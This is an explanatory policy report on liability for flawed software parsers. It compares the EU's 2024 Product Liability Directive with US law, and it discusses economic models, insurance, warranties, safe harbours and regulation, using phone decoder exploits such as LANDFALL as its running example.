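The state-of-the-art defence in Article 11(1)(e) protects a vendor if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Under Recital 52, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so the vendor's own ignorance is irrelevant. This defence should almost never work for a parser, since even the Dolby flaw was within reach of a skilled researcher. The relevant period can also include the time when the manufacturer still controlled the product through updates, so a company that supports a phone for years may have to keep up with better bug-finding tools.

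Under Article 15, vendors cannot limit or exclude their liability to the injured person by contract. A licence that capped damages at the price of the phone would not affect her claim.

### Which countries are ready, and which phones are covered

The directive entered into force in December 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, which gave governments two years to prepare. Many have been slow. Reed Smith's survey from August 2026, brought up to date for Germany and Austria, gives this picture:

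| Stage | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania, Germany |
| Draft law prepared by August | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Draft law published in October | Austria |
| First steps only in August | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress in August | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

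Some of the countries with drafts may have passed them since; the Netherlands and Slovakia were aiming for the autumn. Germany's parliament adopted its law on 8 October. Januschewsky reports that Austria had not sent a government bill to parliament by 4 December, so it will almost certainly be late. CMS's *Transposition Time* points out that Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, although it isn't in the EU.

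A directive doesn't normally create obligations for private companies until it becomes national law. A victim in a country that has missed the deadline to pass that law could ask a judge to interpret the old national law in line with the directive, or perhaps seek compensation from the government for the delay, but neither is as good as having the new statute.

The directive limits how much national laws can differ from it, but it leaves some choices open. Finland plans to continue refusing the state-of-the-art defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed less demanding wording for the rule on excessive difficulty. Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the directive allows that wording.

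The new rules cover products first supplied in the EU after 8 December 2026, regardless of when the final customer buys them. A phone that a shop received in November 2026 therefore stays under the old law even if someone buys it for Christmas. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May because the original text gave the wrong day.

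Phones people already own also stay under the old law, which left it uncertain whether software was a product. A later update can bring an old phone under the new rules only if it is a "substantial modification", roughly one that changes what the product does in an unforeseen way and makes it more dangerous. An ordinary security patch wouldn't qualify. The new rules would not have helped the possible LANDFALL victims anyway, because the attacks came too early and the countries Unit 42 identified are all outside the EU.

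### Objections from industry and consumer groups

German industry objects mainly to the rules' scope. BDI's *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026), an entry in the parliamentary lobbying register by the country's main industry federation, criticises the extension to software. But the federation welcomed the German government's decision not to add stricter rules of its own. DIHK's *Product liability extended*, from the German chambers of commerce, highlights the lack of a liability cap and the new disclosure duties, and predicts more lawsuits.

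The strongest of these complaints is that the directive doesn't cap liability. If an attack erased photographs from 10 million phones and each owner could claim €300, the total would be €3 billion. But the directive already excludes the losses that worry Musser most. Companies can't claim, and nobody can claim for pure economic loss, so claims from an outage like CrowdStrike's would be far smaller than its total cost.

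BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, had called for the reform to place the burden of proof on manufacturers and abolish the state-of-the-art defence. The directive adopts neither proposal. For a closed decoder, the burden of proof matters much more, since the defence would rarely succeed anyway. The directive's presumptions meet much of BEUC's demand on proof, but the owner still has to find a lawyer and an expert willing to start work on a small claim. Neither proposal would help someone whose only injury was surveillance.

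### The same case under European and American law

The table assumes a phone covered by the new rules, in a country that has implemented them. American results vary by state.

| Element | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Is the decoder a product? | Yes | The phone is; courts disagree about software alone |
| Test for a defect | Safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires | Consumer expectations, risk-utility or both; many states require a safer alternative design |
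| Decoder's maker and phone maker | Both liable for the full amount, though the decoder's maker can blame the phone's design | Both can be liable; shares and defences vary |
| Unpaid open-source authors | Excluded; a company that builds in their code is liable | Probably outside strict liability; negligence is uncertain |
| Access to source code and test records | Court can order disclosure once the claim is plausible; refusal leads to a presumed defect | Broad discovery, but expensive |
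| No specific flaw found | Court presumes a defect if proof is excessively difficult and a defect is likely | Malfunction rule may help, but some courts demand inspection first |
| A criminal exploited the flaw | Doesn't reduce the vendor's liability | Usually depends on foreseeability; some states let juries assign fault to the criminal |
| Victim ignored a patch | May reduce or defeat the claim | Usually reduces the award; some states bar claimants who are mostly at fault |
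| A later update created the danger | Manufacturer remains liable if it controlled the update | Harder in strict liability; negligence is available |
| Surveillance alone | No compensation without a medically recognised injury | Difficult in negligence without physical harm |
| Deleted family photographs | Cost of recovery and other material loss | Unsettled, because courts may not treat files as property |
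| A company's lost business | No claim | Economic loss rule usually bars it, leaving the contract |
| Licence that excludes liability | No effect on the victim's claim | Often effective for financial loss, much weaker for personal injury |
| Likely result for the phone's owner | Good prospects for the treatment and the photographs, none for the spying itself | Uncertain on almost every element, with the best prospects for any physical injury |

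## Whether liability would change how vendors build software

A vendor that skips three months of testing can sell its program sooner and saves the cost of testing. If an attacker later exploits a flaw that the testing would have found, users bear most of the cost. Biczók, Romanosky and Liu (2025), in *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software*, argue that vendors therefore have every incentive to rush. Liability is meant to shift that cost to the vendor, so that it tests whenever testing costs less than the harm it would prevent.

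Customers can't push vendors toward safer software through their purchases if they can't tell a safe program from a dangerous one. In *Lemons and Liability*, a 2023 conference talk, Woods gave the example of a program that costs $200,000 to build securely and $100,000 to build without security reviews. Buyers who see no difference won't pay extra for the secure version, so the careful vendor loses money. Shipping only a closed binary makes the difference even harder to see. Woods then asked which version a vendor would build if it owed $1 million for any breach. On his figures, spending the extra $100,000 saves the vendor money on average if it lowers the chance of a breach by more than 10 percentage points.

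Economists usually want to put the cost of harm on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, which isn't always the vendor. In *Tort Liability for Software Developers*, Beard, Ford and colleagues distinguish software built into a product, such as a car's brakes, from software that users install and maintain themselves. They think strict liability may suit built-in software, because users can do little to prevent the harm, but could give users less reason to take care with software they maintain. A preinstalled decoder is clearly built in, and about the only precaution its owner can take is to install updates.

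### August and Tunca's model

Making vendors pay can also backfire. August and Tunca (2011), in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, modelled a vendor whose customers share a network. They assumed that:

- patching costs customers time and money, so some don't do it;
- each customer who doesn't patch increases the risk to everyone else;
- attackers sometimes strike before a patch exists (a zero-day attack);
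- the vendor sets the price and, in the long run, can also spend money on making flaws less likely.

They compared three policies by their effect on social welfare, meaning the total benefit to the vendor and its customers after all costs. The vendor could owe compensation for losses from zero-day attacks, it could owe customers the cost of patching, or the government could set a minimum security standard. The long-run results depend on how common zero-day attacks are:

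| Policy | Zero-day attacks rare | Zero-day attacks common |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for losses | Can raise both security spending and welfare | Ineffective |
| Liability for patching costs | Making the vendor pay the full cost can be best | Paying part of the cost helps if patching is cheap |
| Security standard | Can work better than either kind of liability | Worse than sharing patching costs, unless patching is expensive |

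In the short run, before the vendor can improve the program, liability for losses doesn't raise welfare. August explains in *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* that the vendor tends to raise its price so that fewer customers can claim against it.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how liability can do harm. Suppose 1,000 people would pay $100 for a program, another 1,000 would pay $60, and none of them thinks about security. The vendor charges $60 and earns $120,000. Attacks spread between users, so the expected loss is $20 per user with 2,000 users but $10 with 1,000. If the vendor has to cover these losses, it keeps $80,000 by selling to everyone at $60 or $90,000 by selling only to the first group at $100, so it raises the price. Attack losses fall by $30,000, but 1,000 people go without a program worth $60,000 to them.

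This concern is valid for software on office networks but applies less to a phone decoder. A phone maker can stop a risky decoder from processing strangers' messages and still sell the phone at the same price. The LANDFALL attackers also seem to have sent pictures to chosen targets, so one owner's failure to patch did little harm to others. But LANDFALL began as a zero-day attack, and the model supports liability for losses least where such attacks are common.

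Other models also favour splitting the cost. Lam (2015) found that combining a minimum security standard with a payment smaller than the customers' losses can give the best result. *Security Patch Management* considers a vendor that releases patches on one schedule and a customer that installs them on another. Sharing the cost of patching can align the schedules, but liability alone does not always do so. All these results depend on their assumptions, and none of the models was designed for the case of an injured phone owner who had never heard of the faulty code.

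### Three designs for a liability law

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's 2020 proposal focuses on flaws that a vendor knows about and hasn't patched. It would make "final goods assemblers" liable, which for a phone means the phone maker, not Dolby or Quramsoft. According to *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software* (Musser 2025), the proposal would cover economic losses above $75,000, so it would do little for an individual whose phone was hacked.

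Under the proposal's 90-day limit for patches, Samsung's time to fix the DNG flaw would have run out on 24 December 2024, more than three months before it released its patch. Someone infected the following February could have relied on the rule if their losses were large enough, but someone infected in July 2024 could not have. Samsung would also have narrowly missed the Qmage deadline of 27 April 2020. It is less clear whether Google would have met the limit for the Dolby flaw, because it shipped the Pixel patch 89 days after its Pixel team received the fix but 109 days after the first fixes reached ChromeOS.

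A 90-day limit gives vendors a good reason to act on reports but little reason to look for flaws themselves, because a company that never tests its decoder may know of nothing to patch.

Dempsey would first set a minimum standard for the product by prohibiting certain flaws. Regulators would choose these from the flaws that attackers commonly exploit, Livesay (2024) reports in *Stanford’s Dempsey calls for mix of legislation and standards*. Vendors could also be liable for less obvious flaws, but a safe harbour would limit that liability if they had followed a secure development process. Unlike process rules alone, this arrangement would not let vendors use good paperwork to excuse basic mistakes in their code.

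*Shields Up For Software* (Bambauer and Teplinsky, 2023) proposes holding vendors to a standard of reasonable care, with two exceptions. A vendor would be automatically liable for listed bad practices, such as fixed passwords. A safe harbour would make it immune for listed good practices, but only for the part of the program that follows them. The suggested good practices include using memory-safe languages and checking the type and length of incoming data. A vendor that wrote a decoder in Rust might therefore gain immunity for memory errors but not for accepting a forged signature.

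Under the proposal, CISA would revise both lists every year. Immunity would cover old code immediately, while automatic liability for it would start after three years, with extensions of up to two more. The delay is fair to vendors that wrote their decoders before the rules existed, but it would leave the most neglected code on people's phones outside the automatic rule for up to five years. People could still sue for negligence over that code.

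### A sample rule for parsers

Dempsey's approach needs rules precise enough for an expert to check. A rule for parsers might read:

> A vendor is liable for harm that an attacker causes through a parser that accepts files or messages from strangers if the parser (1) uses a length, count or position from the input to read, write or set aside memory without first checking it against the data received and the memory available, or (2) does arithmetic on such a number without checking that the result fits in the space that stores it. The vendor is not liable under this rule if the program stops before reading or writing outside the intended memory.

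| Flaw | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | Yes | The code trusted the stated length of a message |
| Qmage | Yes, where a crash came from an unchecked size | The decoder had few or no bounds checks |
| DNG flaw used by LANDFALL | Yes | The layer number is a position taken from the file |
| Dolby | Yes, under clause 2 | Rounding up made a large length wrap round to a small one |
| Android "Master Key" | No | Two parsers interpreted one package differently, without a memory error |
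| Use of memory after releasing it | No | The program uses memory at the wrong time, whatever the stated length |
| CrowdStrike's 2024 update | No | CrowdStrike supplied the faulty file itself, so there was no attacker |

The rule would help a victim who has only the binary, since an expert can look for a missing check without the vendor's testing records. It would also make Dolby liable for a flaw that fuzzing would probably have missed. This is less harsh than it looks, because the last sentence of the rule gives vendors a practical way to comply without finding every mistake. Apple's version of the decoder, which added a bounds check, would have complied.

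The rule also doesn't cover whether a phone should send strangers' files to a decoder meant for icons. Such design problems are hard to put on a list of forbidden code. According to an article in Lawfare, nine design-level weaknesses are among the 25 that MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government, considers most dangerous. A vendor might still be liable for such weaknesses under the more flexible part of Dempsey's scheme, where its development process would matter.

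### American policy from 2023 to 2026

In its March 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, the Biden administration complained that "too many vendors ignore best practices" (quoted in Woods, 2024, *Software Liability and Insurance*). It promised legislation to make careless vendors liable and give careful ones a safe harbour.

Congress didn't pass such a law. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, attributes the delay to disagreement over how to define the standard of care. A policy director at the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, also opposed liability, arguing that it would distract companies from "higher-value activities", according to vtrandy's newsletter *Cybersecurity’s Original Sin (Standalone)*. The newsletter adds that Congress and the government adopted nearly all the Solarium Commission's recommendations,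 but not the one on liability.

The Trump administration changed direction. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that a June 2025 executive order withdrew some detailed security requirements for federal technology. In January 2026 the administration stopped requiring signed statements from federal software suppliers, and on 6 March it released its own cyber strategy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) describes the new strategy's promise to avoid costly checklists as one of the clearest breaks with the 2023 strategy.

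CPO Magazine quotes the new strategy as promising to "streamline cyber regulations to reduce compliance burdens, address liability," and align regulators with industry. It is unclear whether the administration wants more liability or less, but the rest of the sentence suggests less.

In autumn 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The bill targets companies whose agents do the hacking, not those that shipped the vulnerable parser. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

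Another Senate proposal, a telecommunications security bill, would reduce liability. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, published in November by the privacy group EPIC, criticises the bill for limiting both lawsuits and state enforcement against major technology companies. At the end of 2026, federal policy therefore offers little support to someone suing over a decoder, who still has to rely mainly on state tort law.

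### Insurance

If vendors become liable, many will buy insurance, and a vendor whose insurer pays for its mistakes may have less incentive to build safer software, a problem called moral hazard. Insurers could prevent this by charging careless vendors more. But Woods notes that cyber insurers have had little power to impose conditions on customers, because too many insurers are competing for their business.

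Some vendors already have insurance, while their customers struggle to recover any of their losses. In 2023, attackers exploited a file-transfer program made by Progress Software, affecting more than 40 million people. Dark Reading's *Software Security* reports that the company planned to collect the full $15 million from its cyber insurance and had so far avoided liability for customers' losses.

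Woods wants the victim's insurer to sue the vendor after paying the victim. Insurers have lawyers, money and claims records from thousands of companies. He describes one attempt, against Accellion, whose file-transfer software attackers had used to hold a customer to ransom. The insurer sought about $2.4 million, including a $2 million ransom. Accellion replied that its contract capped its liability at the fees the customer had paid, about $42,000. The parties settled without either paying the other.

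To make such lawsuits worthwhile, Woods would void contract terms that stop insurers from suing, have courts ignore insurance payments when setting damages, and probably repay the insurer before the customer. He works for a cyber insurance company, which would benefit from these rules. His proposal would help a business with a hacked server much more than a phone owner, who is unlikely to have cyber insurance.

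Insurers' records could also help prove that a product is dangerous. In Woods' example, customers with a particular program for remote access to a company's network are three times as likely to make a claim as customers without it. If the program caused the whole difference, it would be responsible for two-thirds of those customers' claims. Woods warns against assuming this too quickly, because companies that choose the program may have worse security in other ways. Even so, an insurer can compare them with customers who don't use the program, while a group of victims who all used it can't make that comparison.

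### Cyber warranties

Some security companies have voluntarily accepted a limited kind of liability. In 2014 WhiteHat Security promised customers up to $250,000 towards the cost of a breach. By early 2023 Woods had found 14 companies offering such warranties, with limits from $50,000 to $5 million. In one set of customer ratings, 23% of the products for protecting individual computers came with a warranty. Those products scored 4.81 on average, against 4.46 for the others.

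This is weak evidence that liability improves security. The ratings measure customer satisfaction, not breaches, and companies with better products may be more willing to offer a warranty.

The terms can also make the promises much smaller than they look. One $5 million limit fell to $250,000 for customers with 500 terabytes of data or less, and some companies paid at most $1,000 per computer. A firm that tested applications covered only vulnerabilities that were publicly known at the time of the test. A warranty like that on Samsung phones would have paid nothing to the first victims of LANDFALL. It is reasonable for a vendor to limit its promises, but one that chooses its own exclusions will tend to exclude the attacks it is least able to stop.

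### Evidence from other industries

Nobody has been able to measure the effect of broad liability on software security, because no large country has had such liability for long enough. Studies of liability for other products give mixed results, partly because they measure different things.

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared US manufacturers' expected liability costs with their research spending. At average liability costs, liability was associated with 15% more research spending relative to sales. At very high costs, it was associated with less. This fits the idea that moderate liability encourages companies to design safer products, while extreme liability makes them abandon risky ones.

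*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines what happened when component suppliers were sued. Around 1990, patients with failed jaw implants sued companies such as DuPont, which had supplied only the raw material. Some suppliers then stopped selling to implant makers, and patents for implants fell by roughly a third relative to patents for other medical devices.

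This is the most worrying study for anyone who wants to sue suppliers like Dolby. But implants were a tiny part of DuPont's business, so it could easily leave that market, whereas decoders are central to Dolby's. A company that supplies a small, cheap library to thousands of customers is more likely to leave. The study also counted patents, and some of the abandoned designs may have been unsafe.

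By contrast, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), an earlier study by the same economists, found that patents for medical devices fell by roughly 14% when US states limited doctors' liability. Doctors who faced fewer lawsuits apparently had less reason to buy devices that made treatment safer. Liability for decoders could similarly increase demand for safer languages and testing tools.

The evidence on safety gives less support for liability. Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, compared US states over two decades and estimated that laws restricting lawsuits led to more than 10,000 fewer accidental deaths. The laws may have done this by making useful products and medical care cheaper. But they covered many kinds of lawsuit, so the result is weak evidence about any one industry.

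*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that customers and regulators already push makers of widely sold products towards safety. It also estimates that for every dollar a victim receives, about another dollar is spent on legal and administrative costs. That expense is a serious objection to suing over small losses. The argument about customers is weak for a closed decoder, because hardly anyone buying a Samsung phone could have learned that it contained Qmage, whereas car buyers can learn which models have bad safety records.

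### Ruinous damages

Musser worries about ruinous claims partly because the market is concentrated. Four companies hold more than half the market for the kind of protection CrowdStrike sells, and CrowdStrike alone has 20%. Bankrupting one of them could leave its customers less secure.

A limit on damages is hard to write. A cap on each lawsuit doesn't limit the vendor's total liability. If the cap covers all the lawsuits together, the first victims to win may take all the money, so every victim has a reason to sue immediately.

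Musser suggests letting the vendor combine all claims over one flaw into a single class action that nobody can leave. The court would then divide a fund equal to a fixed percentage of the vendor's annual profits. If the fund were $400 million and the claims came to $4 billion, each victim would get 10% of their loss. This would stop large businesses from taking all the money before individuals had found a lawyer. But because the fund depends on profits, a vendor making a loss might owe nothing. Using a percentage of revenue would avoid that.

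The worry is less serious for physical injuries and deleted photographs than for business losses. A law could start with those narrower harms, as the European Union's does. Musser considers similarly starting with medical devices and self-driving cars, but thinks this would not be enough.

### Rushed patches

Musser worried that a 90-day deadline would lead to hasty patches, and AI has strengthened that concern because it can produce more bug reports than a vendor can handle. A ProPublica investigation republished by Techdirt describes a May 2026 Microsoft meeting about flaws found by Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview. In April alone, the model had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's workplace document-sharing program. A manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up.

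Requiring Microsoft to repair all 231 within 90 days regardless of the risk would be foolish. But a vendor can often protect users before it finishes a repair. Google, for example, could have stopped automatically decoding Dolby audio in messages while it tested the new binary. A sensible law would let a vendor meet the deadline with a temporary measure like this. It would also make the vendor liable for a carelessly tested patch, because a vendor liable only for slow patches has too much reason to hurry.

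### Box-ticking and failed evaluation schemes

If a safe harbour makes a vendor immune once it has followed the listed steps, the vendor has little reason to do anything more. Bambauer and Teplinsky accept that their minimum could become the most that vendors do, and answer that it should be demanding enough to give good security even then. That will be difficult when attackers' methods change faster than the list.

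In 2018 Ohio gave companies a safe harbour in lawsuits over data breaches, based mainly on NIST standards. In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Choi describes the hope for a similar safe harbour in software liability as a hope for a "quick-fix solution". NIST's framework for software isn't a checklist, so a court would have to decide how much of it a vendor needed to follow.

Official attempts to certify secure software have a poor record. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) describes one of them, a US Defense Department standard from the 1980s for rating the security of computer systems. Government evaluations took so long that vendors had often moved on to a newer version before an evaluation finished. Steve Lipner, who wrote the paper, led a project at Digital Equipment Corporation to build a system that would earn the highest rating. The company cancelled it in 1990, largely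 because too few customers wanted to buy it.

An international scheme called the Common Criteria later replaced the Orange Book. Windows 2000 received a certificate under it in October 2002. Less than a year later, the Blaster worm spread through a buffer overflow in the part of Windows that handled requests from other computers. The certificate showed that the system had certain security features and documents, but not that its parsers checked their input.

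This history is a good reason to reject a safe harbour based on certificates alone. Tschider has proposed basing one on existing private certifications, which would cost taxpayers little but carry the same risk. An auditor could instead fuzz the exact binary that the vendor ships and repeat the test after each update. Automated testing is now cheap enough to make this realistic for a decoder. Such testing would still miss flaws like Dolby's, so passing should count in the vendor's favour without making the vendor immune from liability.

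### Small developers

Compliance costs weigh more on small companies. A $200,000 outside audit would take 20% of annual revenue at a company with $1 million in sales, but 0.02% at one with $1 billion. Large vendors might welcome rules that drove smaller competitors out.

Bambauer and Teplinsky would limit damages for small developers, except where their software is mainly for critical infrastructure, and would subsidise compliance costs for the first few years. They point out that the threat of a judgment large enough to put a company out of business will make it take security seriously, even if the judgment is less than the full cost of the harm. This seems right for companies, but a low cap would leave a badly injured person without full compensation. Making the phone maker pay the rest would be fairer, since it chose the supplier and can insist on test results.

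A company's size is also a poor guide to the risk its code creates. Quramsoft is far smaller than Samsung, yet its code ran on millions of phones. An exemption for all small companies would let a large phone maker reduce its own testing and buy risky components from companies that had little to lose. Exempting unpaid volunteers is much easier to justify.

### Procurement rules and direct regulation

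Governments can also improve software by refusing to buy products that don't meet their standards. They can do this without waiting for someone to be injured or arguing about whether code is a product. Bambauer and Teplinsky suggest it as a fallback if Congress won't pass a liability law. Phone makers that sell to federal agencies would probably use the same decoders in all their phones, so private customers would benefit too.

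The signed statements that federal agencies used to collect from suppliers were a modest version of this. After the White House withdrew the requirement, Lipner wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that it hadn't been especially burdensome. His organisation, SAFECode, represents software companies, so his view carries weight against the White House's complaint. SAFECode's main concern was that the form covered only some of NIST's recommended practices. But a signature is weak evidence of secure code, and an agency would learn more by testing the product.

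Direct regulation applies even to companies that don't sell to the government. Martin reports that under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, regulators will be able to fine manufacturers up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €200 billion, the maximum would be €5 billion. The owner of a hacked phone in Germany might recover only a few thousand euros, and many owners would never sue. A regulator can also act when spyware has copied someone's messages without causing any damage that a court would compensate.

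Britain is considering both approaches. In its October 2026 budget, the government promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for breaches. The Law Commission has proposed treating software as a product under the country's 1987 consumer protection law. A parliamentary committee had already urged the government to make a voluntary software security code binding, with penalties. The Business Software Alliance has also lobbied in Britain against making vendors liable, arguing that it would stifle innovation.

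But fines don't compensate anybody, and regulators can only enforce rules that politicians keep in place. The White House ended the American supplier statements with a single memo. A negligence claim is slower and much more expensive, but an injured person can bring one whatever the administration thinks of software regulation.
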